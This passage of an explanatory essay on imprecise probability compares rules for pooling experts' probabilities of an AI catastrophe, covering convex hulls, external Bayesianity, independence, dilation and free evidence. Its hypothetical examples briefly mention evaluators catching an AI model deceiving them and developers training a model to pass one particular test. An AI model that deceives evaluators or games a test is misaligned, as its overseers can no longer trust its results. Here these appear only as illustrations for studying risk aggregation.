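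Elkin and Pettigrew also state that no single-valued rule combines boundedness with external Bayesianity. That is too strong, even if we leave dictators aside. The arithmetic average of the experts' odds for D is about 0.129, a probability of 0.114. This is within the experts' range, and multiplying by 6 before or after averaging gives the same result. However, the rule's output depends on whether one averages the odds for D or the odds against it, and averaging the odds against D gives D a probability of only 0.003. With more than two outcomes, the rule needs a reference outcome to measure the others against, and the group's figure for loss of control then depends partly on what the experts think about the reference outcome. So eventwise independence fails here as well. The impossibility result depends mostly on that condition, and anyone willing to give it up can have an average that responds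 properly to shared evidence.

### How a set meets the conditions

If the rule instead returns the experts' functions as a set, updating each member on W turns {0.001, 0.05, 0.25} into {0.006, 0.24, 0.667}. The experts get the same three numbers if they update first and form the set afterwards.

The convex hull needs a proof, because it contains the very averages that caused the trouble. Stewart and Ojea Quintana supply one, and it turns on the same shift of weights. Take any compromise in the hull, with weights α₁, …, αₙ. Updating it on E produces an average of the updated experts in which expert i has the weight

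βᵢ = αᵢ × Pᵢ(E) / (α₁ × P₁(E) + … + αₙ × Pₙ(E)).

Since this is a weighted average of updated experts, it belongs to the hull that the experts would form if they updated first. Conversely, any weights β on the updated experts come from weights α on the original experts proportional to βᵢ / Pᵢ(E), and the original hull contains every weighting. The two hulls are therefore identical, although the evidence changes the weights behind each compromise. In the example, both orders lead to [0.006, 0.667]. This interval contains both figures that the linear pool gave, 0.304 in one order and 0.401 in the other. The 0.304 comes from updating a compromise that gave D about 0.068.

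The other conditions are easier to check. The hull's values for X fill the interval from the experts' lowest value to their highest, so they depend only on the experts' values for X and stay within the experts' range. If the experts agree on X, the interval is a single point. Marginalisation then follows from Stewart and Ojea Quintana's extension of McConway's equivalence to rules that return sets. No expert can dictate the result, because the set includes every expert's probability function.

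The table compares the rules, leaving aside averages that give one expert all the weight.

| Condition | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Convex hull | Experts' functions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eventwise independence and marginalisation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boundedness | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
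| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | No | No |

Also, even when all the experts judge two events to be independent, the events can be dependent under some of the compromises in the hull. This is relevant to whether the hull should include those compromises.

Individualwise Bayesianity, the last row, is Dietrich and List's condition for private evidence. It requires that when only one expert learns something and updates, the group ends up with the same opinion as if it had pooled first and then updated the pool on that evidence. The set fails this condition. Suppose two experts both give D a probability of 0.05, and only one of them learns of W. The set becomes {0.05, 0.24}, whereas updating the group's original opinion would give 0.24 alone.

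No pooling rule that preserves unanimity can meet this condition, whether it produces a set or a single probability. The same pair of opinions, 0.05 and 0.24, could have arisen from two experts who both started at 0.24, one of whom then learned something six times as probable if D is false. Individualwise Bayesianity would require the group to give D exactly 0.24 in the first history and exactly 0.05 in the second, but a pooling rule depends only on the two opinions, so it must give the same result in both.

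Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider the failure desirable, because what only one member knows is not common ground. That is reasonable for a panel whose members have all read the same papers, but less so if one of them has seen confidential test results from an AI company, since the set then represents that member's extra knowledge as mere disagreement. For private information, Dietrich and List prefer multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities by those of a fixed calibrating function and then rescales the result. They prove that only multiplicative rules are individualwise Bayesian.

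### Other ways of learning

Evidence is sometimes uncertain. If the experts read a garbled report that W may have happened, each expert's probability for W should rise without reaching 1. Under a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, if an expert's new probability for W is q, their new probability for D should be q × P(D given W) + (1 − q) × P(D given not W).

Two experts could learn "the same thing" from the report in two senses. If they agree on how strongly it supports W, they multiply their odds for W by the same factor, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the hull is then the same whether pooling comes before or after updating. If they instead both adopt the same final probability for W, the order can matter. In Stewart and Ojea Quintana's counterexample, which has two experts and four outcomes, an updated compromise gives one outcome a probability of 4/21, about 0.190.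 The only compromise between the updated experts that could match it gives that outcome 16/81, about 0.198, so the two hulls differ. The order doesn't matter for the set of the experts' functions alone, because each function is updated separately.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana also consider imaging, a rule that the philosopher David Lewis devised in connection with conditionals. Some philosophers use it for suppositions contrary to fact, such as what would have happened if every AI company had paused in 2025. Imaging takes the probability of each possibility in which the supposition is false and moves it to the most similar possibility in which the supposition is true. The linear pool commutes with imaging but not with ordinary updating, and the reverse is true of the geometric pool. No single-valued rule commutes with both imaging and ordinary updating, but the hull does. The importance of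 this result depends on whether imaging is a good rule, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana stay neutral on that. Many critics complain that nobody has given a defensible account of "most similar". *Radical Pooling and Imprecise Probabilities* (Ojea Quintana 2024) extends the results to experts who disagree about which possibilities there are.

### Is this still aggregation?

The impossibility theorems concern rules that return one function, whereas the hull meets versions of the conditions rewritten for sets, so one could object that Stewart and Ojea Quintana have solved the problem by changing it. They answer that each rewritten condition reduces to the original when the set has one member, and that the reasons for accepting the conditions never depended on getting a single number. This seems right for external Bayesianity, because using a set removes the original complaint that the group's opinion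 depended on whether the experts updated on new evidence before or after their opinions were pooled.

The rewritten conditions still exclude some rules. One example is a rule that returns the experts' common probability function if they agree on everything, and otherwise returns every possible probability function. If two experts agreed about D but disagreed about tomorrow's weather, this rule would give the group a range of 0 to 1 for D, which violates eventwise independence. Non-dictatorship, however, is now a much weaker condition, since any rule that keeps every expert's function meets it.

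That points to a blunter objection, that returning a set amounts to declining to aggregate. Stewart and Ojea Quintana concede that this is true in a sense, if aggregating means averaging, and reply that a set still represents the group's opinion and is usable in inference and decisions. But the concession is a large one. The set of the experts' functions is the profile with the names and the head count removed. Ninety-nine experts at 0.05 and one at 0.25 produce the same set as one at 0.05 and ninety-nine at 0.25. The set commutes with updating so easily because the rule has combined nothing. (Nor can such a set ever shrink as experts join, as the decision theorist Robert Nau objected.)

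Work on voting suggests that the concession may be hard to avoid. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that, under conditions resembling unanimity and eventwise independence, the only way to combine complete preference rankings is to let a single voter dictate. In a separate paper, Dietrich and List explain why the same kinds of conditions lead to linear pooling for probabilities but to dictatorship for preferences and for yes-or-no judgements. Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling*, treat voting and pooling together by representing each opinion as the collection of bets that a person would accept. If the group must take a view on every bet, one member dictates, as in Arrow's theorem. If it may leave some bets undecided, the group adopts the unanimous judgements of some subgroup. If the rule must also treat everybody alike, that subgroup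 is the whole group, which then accepts a bet only if every member does.

Casanova and colleagues do not take this as a recommendation. Under their theorem's analogue of eventwise independence, the group's decision on a bet depends only on which members accept it, not on how attractive they find it. They think this suits voting better than pooling beliefs. They also point out that the hull is the special case, within a wider family of rules, that expresses total ignorance about how much each expert's opinion should count, and that it can therefore be very imprecise.

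### Should the weights stay fixed?

The opposite strategy is to defend the linear pool by denying that it has to meet external Bayesianity. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek made a similar argument, on the grounds that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one. This is fair for an average that is published and never updated. It helps less when a government adopts 10% as its working figure and later has to decide how to revise it given W.

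Elkin and Pettigrew offer a better defence, based on Raiffa's formula. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert at judging horses. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel's track record is now better than Fang's, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. Raiffa's formula gives him exactly that extra weight. On this view, 0.401 is the right answer in the example with W, and 0.304 is wrong because it keeps the weights equal after C predicted W better than A did. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that violating external Bayesianity may not be a devastating objection to linear pooling.

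This removes the inconsistency and suits a single decision maker very well. If the weights are that person's probabilities that each expert is right, Raiffa's formula is Bayes' rule applied to them. It is harder to use for a panel, because the group's opinion then depends on what the experts used to expect as well as what they think now, so a survey of their current opinions is not enough to compute it. The result also depends heavily on when the weights were equal. AI researchers had already seen years of evidence when they answered the 2023 survey. Giving them equal weights in 2023 is incompatible with having given them equal weights in 2015, unless they all found the events in between equally probable, and there is no obvious reason to choose one starting year over another.

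The group doesn't have to choose starting weights for the hull, because the hull includes every possible choice. For the same reason, C gets no extra weight for having predicted W, unless the group adds a rule for dropping members who predicted badly.

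## Whether the set should include compromises between the experts

A set that contains only A, B and C's own functions (an unmixed set) has the same bounds as their convex hull. The convex hull also includes compromises between them, such as a function that gives D a probability of 0.10, which none of the three experts holds.

### Levi's case for the hull

Levi argues that people who suspend judgement on a question should not rule out in advance any answer that inquiry might lead them to. When two people's probabilities differ, the weighted averages of those probabilities have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict" (Levi, quoted in Stewart and Ojea Quintana), so a group that has not yet settled its disagreement should keep them all. On Levi's view, no single set of weights is uniquely rational, so the group can't just pick one average and drop the rest.

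One objection is that A, B and C already agree in rejecting 0.10. Stewart and Ojea Quintana consider this objection and reply that ruling out fewer functions is a weaker commitment, which suits a group starting an inquiry. But the same reasoning would admit any function, so limiting the set to arithmetic averages needs a separate justification. The geometric pool is also a compromise, and the hull often excludes it, for example when two experts agree about D but disagree about its likely cause.

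Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that could justify limiting the set to the hull. It uses standard measures of accuracy, on which a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth and to 0 for a falsehood. For any function outside the hull, but for none inside it, there is an alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate. The experts therefore share a reason to reject everything outside the hull. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that this is not by itself a reason to include everything inside it.

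### Opinions that nobody holds

The hull looks least natural when opinion is clustered. Suppose one member of a two-person panel gives a probability of 0.12% and the other gives 20%, the final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The hull includes 8%, which both members reject, and a reader who sees only the hull cannot tell that no one gave a probability between the two ends.

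*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli 2013, first published in 1992) describes a case in which a compromise is certainly wrong. A die is made so that either 1 has a probability of 1/12 and 2 a probability of 3/12, or the reverse, while the other faces have 1/6 each. The convex hull of these two possibilities contains the probability function for a fair die, although everyone knows that the die is biased. Kyburg and Pittarelli allow that any odds in the range are reasonable for a single bet. Over a long series of throws, however, only the odds at one of the two extremes will break even.

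This carries over to AI risk only in part, because D will happen once or not at all. Someone who thinks the two biases are equally likely should give the first throw a 1/6 chance of landing on 1. They would be wrong to stick to 1/6 after seeing a thousand throws. Similarly, 8% could be a sensible credence for someone who cannot tell which of the two panel members is right, though it is a poor description of what either member thinks.

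Compromises can also reverse a preference that everyone shares. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see *Ocean*, which is either a nature documentary or a heist film. Jasper is 75% sure that it is a documentary and would value that at 3 and a heist film at −5. Kamal is 75% sure that it is a heist film and has the opposite tastes. Each expects a value of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home. If they average their probabilities, the expected value of going is −1 by either person's tastes. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish used this kind of reversal against Levi in 1989, and Levi replied that a group need not share its members' unanimous preferences. His reply is defensible here, since Jasper and Kamal agree only because each is confident of something the other doubts. Leaving out the averages does not solve the problem,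 because Jasper's probabilities combined with Kamal's tastes give going a value of −3.

For D alone, whether the set includes averages of the experts' probabilities may make little difference in a survey as large as the 2023 one of AI researchers, because the researchers' own answers probably leave few wide gaps for averages to fill. The choice matters more when the experts have opinions about several matters at once.

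### How averaging links unrelated matters

Two propositions are independent according to a probability function if the probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities. Learning that one is true then leaves the probability of the other unchanged.

In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Bill gives a biased coin a 0.25 probability of landing heads and gives rain today 0.7, while Sue gives heads 0.6 and rain 0.4. Both are sure that the coin and the weather are independent. Their equal-weight average gives heads 0.425 and rain 0.55, but it does not treat the two as independent. It gives "heads and rain" 0.2075, the average of Bill's 0.175 and Sue's 0.24, whereas independence would require 0.425 × 0.55, or about 0.234.

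According to the average, the coin is informative about the weather. Heads lowers the probability of rain from 0.55 to 0.49, and tails raises it to 0.60. By Raiffa's formula, heads raises Sue's weight from 50% to about 71%, because she thought heads more likely than Bill did. Sue doubts that it will rain, so her greater weight lowers the probability of rain.

In general, suppose that two experts, P and Q, both treat X and Y as independent, and that P has weight w. The average's probability for "X and Y" then differs from the product of its separate probabilities by

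w(1 − w) × (P(X) − Q(X)) × (P(Y) − Q(Y)).

This is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the two experts agree about X or about Y. Elkin and Pettigrew trace the result to work by Robert Laddaga in 1977 and by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner in 1983. Lehrer and Wagner thought the accidental correlations were harmless because nobody was likely to be interested in them.

### Where the sure loss comes from

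Elkin and Pettigrew reply that a bookmaker could exploit Bill and Sue if they bet together using their average but still treated the coin and the weather as unrelated. The bookmaker would buy four tickets from them, each paying $1,000 if a particular combination of coin and weather outcomes occurs.

| Outcome | Average | Product of the separate averages | Price of ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, rain | 0.20750 | 0.23375 | $207.50 |
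| Tails, rain | 0.34250 | 0.31625 | $316.25 |
| Heads, no rain | 0.21750 | 0.19125 | $191.25 |
| Tails, no rain | 0.23250 | 0.25875 | $232.50 |

Bill and Sue collect $947.50. Exactly one ticket must pay out $1,000, so they lose $52.50 whatever happens.

In each row the bookmaker pays the lower of two prices, one based on the average and the other on the old judgement of independence. If Bill and Sue priced all four tickets by the average, or all four by independence, they would collect $1,000 and break even. The loss therefore requires a group that pools its probabilities and also keeps a judgement that the pool contradicts. Elkin and Pettigrew locate the error there, but they still count the loss against every pooling rule that fails to preserve independence. That is hasty, because a group that adopts the average and gives up independence has a single coherent probability function, and no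 set of bets that it considers fair can guarantee it a loss.

The argument is even weaker against the hull. If Bill and Sue sold tickets only at or above their upper probabilities, they would charge at least $240, $525, $360 and $240, or $1,365 in all. They would be exposed only if they picked one compromise from the hull, posted its prices and also kept the old judgement.

### Should agreement about irrelevance survive?

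Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, adopt the principle that a group should preserve its members' shared judgements of irrelevance. Suppose everyone in a group of equally competent people thinks their credence in one proposition should stay the same whether or not a second is true, and nobody changes their mind about this on learning of the disagreement. Then the group's resolution should also treat the second proposition as irrelevant to the first.

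Elkin and Wheeler defend the principle with a dilemma for people who average. A gambler can exploit those who keep the judgement of independence alongside the average, much as the bookmaker exploits Bill and Sue. Those who give up that judgement must regard a coin toss as useful for forecasting the weather and should be willing to pay to see the toss.

The second half of the dilemma is more persuasive, and we can use Bill and Sue's numbers to calculate how much they should pay to see the coin if they adopt their average. Suppose they can bet $100 at even money, either on rain or against it. Their average probability of rain is 0.55, so they would bet on rain and expect to gain $10. If they could see the coin first, they would bet against rain after heads and on rain after tails, and would expect to gain $12. By their average, a look at the coin is therefore worth $2, although Bill and Sue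 each think it is worth nothing.

The clause about nobody changing their mind is important. Elkin and Wheeler describe two urns with the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white balls and one red. One person is convinced that most are red, the other that most are white. At first, each thinks that a ball drawn from the first urn would reveal nothing new about the second. Once they discover that they disagree, both should see that the draw would be strong evidence about which of them is right, and hence about the second urn.

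Disagreements about AI probably often resemble the urns. Suppose one expert thinks that each of two companies has a 50% chance of a serious loss-of-control incident, another puts each chance at 10%, and both treat the incidents as independent. An incident at the first company would suggest that the more worried expert understands these systems better, so it should raise an onlooker's probability of an incident at the second. The equal-weight average also rises, from 30% to about 43%. The correlation that looks absurd for Bill and Sue is reasonable here because both disagreements come from a single underlying dispute. Which kind of case it is cannot be determined from the experts' probability functions alone, so somebody has to ask the experts why they disagree.

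### Independence and irrelevance in a set

For a credal set, "the coin is irrelevant to rain" can mean that the coin and rain are independent under every member of the set, which is stochastic independence. It can also mean that the set of probabilities for rain is the same before and after anyone learns how the coin landed, which Levi called confirmational irrelevance. The two coincide when the set has one member.

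Bill and Sue's hull preserves only the second kind. Before the toss, its probabilities for rain fill the interval from 0.4 to 0.7. After the coin lands heads, the equal-weight compromise falls from 0.55 to 0.49, but another compromise falls from about 0.61 to 0.55. Bill and Sue's own probabilities, at the two ends, don't change, so the interval remains [0.4, 0.7]. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the hull always preserves irrelevance in this sense. The unmixed set preserves both kinds because it contains only functions that treat the coin and the weather as independent.

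Defenders of the hull can use this result to answer the independence objection. If the whole set guides inquiry and decisions, as Levi held, the toss doesn't change the group's opinion about rain, and it doesn't matter that some of the compromises treat the two as dependent. Kyburg and Pittarelli would not be satisfied, because they think that judgements of independence often rest on solid knowledge of causes and that experts may build the rest of their opinions around them. Bill and Sue both know that the coin has no connection to the weather, so a function that links the two is an odd thing to call a possible resolution of their dispute.

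Kyburg and Pittarelli add a less convincing argument about betting. An agent thinks that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 and that its tosses are independent. The agent posts odds on pairs of tosses using an equal mixture of the two extremes, which gives two heads a probability of 0.13. An opponent can find bets that are fair at these odds but lose the agent up to $10 a round on average if the coin's true chance is strictly between the extremes. The bets break even if it is exactly 0.1 or 0.5. But the mixture represents the opinion of someone certain that the chance is one of the two extremes. The agent loses by ignoring the values in between, which they had said were possible, and a mixture that included those values would not make the same bets fair.

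A published range can also hide the fact that experts no longer agree on something. Elkin and Wheeler give an example in which two forecasters agree that a coin toss is irrelevant to whether it rains. Two more forecasters then join them, one who thinks heads makes rain more likely and one who thinks it makes rain less likely. For some choices of probabilities, the ranges for heads, for rain, for both together and for rain given heads all stay the same, even though the forecasters no longer all agree that the toss is irrelevant.

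### When the choice affects a decision

Whether including the compromises affects the decision depends on the rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities. Suppose a regulator can license an AI project, license it with monitoring, or refuse it, and consults the two panel members whose probabilities are 0.12% and 20%. The values here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Option | Value without catastrophe | Value with catastrophe | Expected value at 0.12% | At 10% | At 20% |
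|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | 10 | −90 | 9.88 | 0 | −10 |
| License with monitoring | 8 | −52 | 7.93 | 2 | −4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One panel member ranks the plain licence best, and the other ranks refusal best. Monitoring ranks best only for someone whose probability lies between theirs. Under E-admissibility, which permits an option only if some member of the set ranks it best, the unmixed set excludes monitoring and the hull permits it. Kyburg and Pittarelli call the extra option in such cases "unnecessary indecisiveness". A regulator might equally think a divided panel is a good reason to keep a middle course available.

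Other rules give the same answer for both sets. Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, chooses refusal either way. Maximality, which rejects an option only if a single alternative is better according to every member of the set, permits all three either way. The answers match because an option's expected value under a weighted average of the experts is the same weighted average of its expected values under each of them. Its worst case over the hull therefore always occurs at one of the experts' own functions, and an alternative that is better according to every expert is also better according to every compromise. Stewart and Ojea Quintana conclude that the dispute over convexity doesn't matter for anyone who uses rules like these.

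## How new evidence can narrow or widen the range

A panel that keeps its members' probability functions as a set updates each function by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a function drops out if it gave the evidence a probability of zero, since Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Every other function stays, however poorly it predicted the evidence, unless the panel adopts a further rule for removing functions. Whether the range then narrows or widens depends on where it started and on whether the experts agree about what the evidence means.

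### Evidence that everyone reads the same way

A, B and C agree that the warning event W is six times as probable if D is true as if it is false. W therefore multiplies each expert's odds by 6, and its absence multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so the evidence shifts all three experts' log-odds by the same amount. With natural logarithms, A starts at −6.9 and C at −1.1. W adds 1.8 to both, and its absence subtracts 0.8.

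| Situation | A | C | Width of the range | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 5.8 |
| W happens | 0.006 | 0.667 | 0.661 | 5.8 |
| W does not happen | 0.0004 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 5.8 |

The width changes because a fixed gap in log-odds covers much of the probability scale around 0.5 and very little of it near 0 or 1. A run of warnings would therefore widen the range at first and narrow it later. Suppose more warnings arrive, each as informative as W and each independent of the others once it is settled whether D is true. After two warnings the range is [0.035, 0.923], and after five it is [0.886, 0.9996]. By then even A would expect a catastrophe, though A's odds would still be 333 times lower than C's, exactly as at the start. (An expert at exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds and never moves.)

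This is a small example of a general result. Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* cites a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Under a few assumptions, people who start with different probabilities will almost surely come to agree as shared evidence accumulates. But the theorem concerns the long run. There may not be five serious warnings before a catastrophe, and one or two would leave this panel's probabilities further apart than they were at the start.

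A panel also can't design an experiment that is sure to narrow its range. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, prove this for members who update by Bayes' rule and experiments with finitely many possible results. C's numbers illustrate why. C's credence before the observation is an average of C's possible credences after it, weighted by how probable C thinks each result is: 0.225 × 0.667 + 0.775 × 0.129 = 0.25. At least one result must therefore leave C at 0.25 or higher, so the upper bound can't fall every time. Caprio and Seidenfeld show that other procedures can guarantee a narrower range, such as having the members repeatedly average in one another's opinions until they converge, but that requires no evidence.

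### Evidence that widens the range whatever it turns out to be

The reverse can happen. An observation can be sure to widen the range, and the name for this is dilation. Let H₁, …, Hₖ be the possible results of an observation, exactly one of which will occur, and suppose that each has a lower probability above zero. The observation dilates D if, for every result Hᵢ,

lower P(D given Hᵢ) < lower P(D) ≤ upper P(D) < upper P(D given Hᵢ).

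Dilation requires the old range to lie strictly inside the new one for every possible result. Looking for W does not dilate the range for D, because finding W raises the lower bound and not finding it lowers the upper bound. No observation can dilate the range if the experts agree on how likely each result is if D is true and if D is false. Any result that raises one expert's odds then raises everyone's, so both bounds move in the same direction.

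Dilation requires experts who disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose two new hypothetical experts, M and N, both give D a probability of 0.10. Evaluators are about to test an AI model, and both experts give a probability of 0.5 to E, the result that the evaluators catch the model deceiving them. M would see E as a sign of danger. N thinks that developers fix the failures they can see, so N would be more worried by a clean test.

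| | D before the test | D given E | D given not E | D and E both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| N | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Linear pool | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Before the test, the panel's range for D is the single point 0.10. After the test, it widens to [0.02, 0.18], whether or not the evaluators catch the model.

The linear pool stays at 0.10 whatever the test shows, as if the test were irrelevant to D. Neither expert believes that, but a minister who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that the test had been a waste of money. If the panel applies the geometric pool to the answers about D alone, the pooled figure starts at 0.10 and falls to about 0.063 after either result. This is odder, because anyone who knew both experts' views could have predicted the fall before the test took place.

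M and N already disagreed before the test, so learning its result did not take the panel from perfect agreement to a ninefold disagreement. They agreed about D but disagreed about how D and E are related, as the last column of the table shows. Stewart and Nielsen measure the overall disagreement between two people by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any proposition. Before the test, M and N differ most over the proposition that D and E are either both true or both false, to which M gives 0.58 and N gives 0.42, a difference of 0.16. After the test, the overall disagreement is still 0.16, but it is now about D, the proposition that people care about.

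Stewart and Nielsen prove that dilation and growth in overall disagreement can each occur without the other. By their measure, the overall disagreement between A and C grows from 0.249 to 0.661 when W happens, although no dilation occurs. In the other example, which philosophers find paradoxical, the experts are no further apart than before.

The philosopher Roger White has raised a related objection based on the principle of reflection, under which people should already hold any opinion they know they will hold later. If the panel knows that its range will be [0.02, 0.18] tomorrow, it seems that its range should be [0.02, 0.18] today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each member satisfies the principle, and that the two possible later opinions differ even though they have the same range, because M is the pessimist after E and N is the pessimist after a clean test. The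 panel's opinion is its set of functions, and it knows what the bounds of that set will be but not which set it will hold. This reply seems right for a real panel, whose members have plainly done nothing unreasonable. It applies to a single person only if individuals can be in conflict with themselves as groups can.

### The role of independence

An expert treats D and E as positively correlated if learning E would raise the expert's probability for D, and as negatively correlated if learning E would lower it. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993, proved several results in these terms. Pedersen and Wheeler restate those results in *Demystifying Dilation*.

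If an observation dilates D, then for each result, D and that result must be negatively correlated under any function that gives D the lowest probability after the result. That probability is below the panel's old lower bound, so it is also below the function's own old probability for D. Similarly, D and the result must be positively correlated under any function that gives D the highest probability after the result. If the panel's set of functions is convex and includes its boundary, it must also contain a function under which D and the result are independent, because mixing gradually from N's function to M's moves the correlation from negative through zero to positive. For M and N, the equal-weight average is that function.

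These conditions are necessary for dilation but do not guarantee it. Dilation is guaranteed if, for every result, D and that result are negatively correlated under some function that gives D its lowest initial probability, and positively correlated under some function that gives D its highest. M and N easily meet this condition because they give D the same initial probability.

So an observation can't dilate D if every function in the set treats it as independent of D. The compromises between Bill and Sue, who disagreed about a coin and about the weather, do link the two, but heads makes rain less likely in all of them, which is why their interval for rain didn't change.

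Pedersen and Wheeler use this result against the best-known examples of dilation's alleged absurdity. In one, from White, you know nothing about some proposition X. White writes whichever of X and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, hides which side is which, and tosses it. It lands with X showing, so it has landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Your probability for heads must now equal your probability for X, so it has widened from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "not X" had come up. White finds this absurd because the side showing seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. But it is irrelevant only to somebody who gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. To anyone else it is evidence, and somebody who really knew that the two were independent would not have the set of probability functions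 that dilates. The example seems paradoxical because "independent" is used for both situations.

Finding a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient for dilation has proved harder. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed one based on the correlations in functions that come close to the new bounds. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) refuted it with a set of just two functions over four possibilities. All the correlations have the required signs, but one result of learning about the second proposition raises the lower bound of the first from 0.25 to about 0.27, so the first does not dilate. In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019), Pedersen and Wheeler accept the counterexample and point out that learning about the first proposition does dilate the second, since dilation, unlike correlation, need not hold in both directions. Their repaired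 condition, which compares each function's new value with the old bounds of the whole set, is correct but comes close to restating the definition.

Dilation is probably less of a problem for somebody who reports a range for P(doom) than the literature suggests, because a range that is already wide is hard to dilate. For an observation with two possible results to dilate [0.001, 0.25], each result would have to push somebody above 0.25. C, who starts at 0.25, can't rise after both results, because C's credence must fall after one of them. After that result, B could rise from 0.05 to above 0.25 only if B had given the result a probability below 20%. A, who starts at 0.001, would have to have given it a probability below 0.4%. Dilation is mainly a problem for panels whose members start close together, and in those cases the narrow starting range is the misleading figure.

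### Information that a decision maker would pay to avoid

The more serious objection is that dilation conflicts with a result about decisions, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that someone who has a single probability function and maximises expected value never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing.

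Suppose a regulator must license or refuse the model that M and N are discussing. In invented units, a licence is worth 12 without a catastrophe and −88 with one, and refusal is worth 0. The licence therefore has an expected value of 2 if the probability of catastrophe is 0.10, 10 if it is 0.02, and −6 if it is 0.18. Deciding alone and without a test, M would license and expect 2. With a free test, M would license after a clean result and refuse after E, and would expect half of 10, which is 5. M gains from the test, in line with Good's theorem, because M can choose the best option for each result instead of one option for every result. N also expects 5 with the test, by refusing after a clean result and licensing after E.

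Suppose the regulator now adopts both functions as a set and judges each option by its worst case, as Γ-maximin requires. Without the test, both functions value the licence at 2, so the regulator grants it. After either test result, the licence's worst-case value is −6, so the regulator refuses it and gets 0. A regulator who foresees this would give up any amount below 2 units to prevent the test, although both advisers think the test is worth having. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, find the same pattern with two urns that hold ten black and ten white marbles between them in an unknown arrangement. An agent is willing to bet that a marble drawn from one of the urns is black, but will pay not to be told which urn it came from.

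The regulator also predictably changes course. Before the test, the plan with the best worst case is to license regardless of the result, but once the result is in, a regulator following Γ-maximin would refuse either way.

Bradley and Steele set out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, a rational person may have imprecise beliefs, and every plausible decision rule for such beliefs sanctions paying. They resolve it by distinguishing rules that require the payment from rules that only allow it. Γ-maximin requires it, but they prove that the more permissive rule of maximality never does. In the example, a regulator who follows maximality may still license after the test, and both experts value that plan at 2 in advance, so the regulator need not pay to avoid the test. Bradley and Steele prefer rules of this kind, and they note that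 earlier work shows no rule can do better on this point. It still needs explaining why a theory of rational choice would even allow someone to pay to avoid free evidence. But their result shows that much of the trouble comes from Γ-maximin and would not arise in every use of the set.

Grünwald and Halpern (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, defend the worst-case approach by asking what worst case the agent is guarding against. In their simplest example, you know that Y equals 1 with probability 2/3, and you must predict Y after seeing some X whose connection with Y is entirely unknown. Before you see X, the best plan is to predict 1 whatever X shows, which is wrong a third of the time. After you see X, the probability that Y equals 1 could be anything, so the cautious choice is to predict at random, which is wrong half the time.

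Updating on new evidence can be modelled as a game between an agent and a bookie, who picks a probability function from the set. If the bookie must pick before the evidence appears, the agent should make a plan in advance and keep to it afterwards. If the bookie picks after seeing the evidence, the agent should update every function in the set and then choose the option with the best worst-case expected result. In this second game, the evidence can leave the agent worse off because the bookie sees it too. In this model, the agent is consistent as long as it knows which game it is playing and follows the strategy for that game.

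They also work out when each policy is a best worst-case plan. Ignoring the observation is one if, for each probability that the set allows for the outcome, the set contains a function with that probability on which the outcome and the observation are independent. The hull of M and N meets this condition because it contains their equal-weight average. Updating is a best worst-case plan if the set contains every combination of one function's probabilities for the results with updated opinions from any of the functions, possibly a different one for each result. M and N's set fails this condition because it lacks a function that gives D a probability of 0.18 both after E and after a clean test. Such a function would have put D at 0.18 before the test, which neither expert did, so the regulator who refuses after both results is guarding against a view that nobody on the panel holds.

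AI policy seems closer to the game in which the bookie chooses first, because whether visible failures lead to fixes was presumably settled before the evaluators ran the test. In that game, a regulator with no idea whether M or N is right does best, by the worst-case standard, to license regardless of the result. The second game might fit better if a developer could see the result and then decide how to respond, for instance by training the model to pass this particular test. The test doesn't help the regulator in either game. For it to help, the regulator would have to find out whether developers really do fix the failures they catch. The dilated range at least shows that this is the question to investigate, which the linear pool's steady 0.10 does not.

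### Attempts to design dilation away

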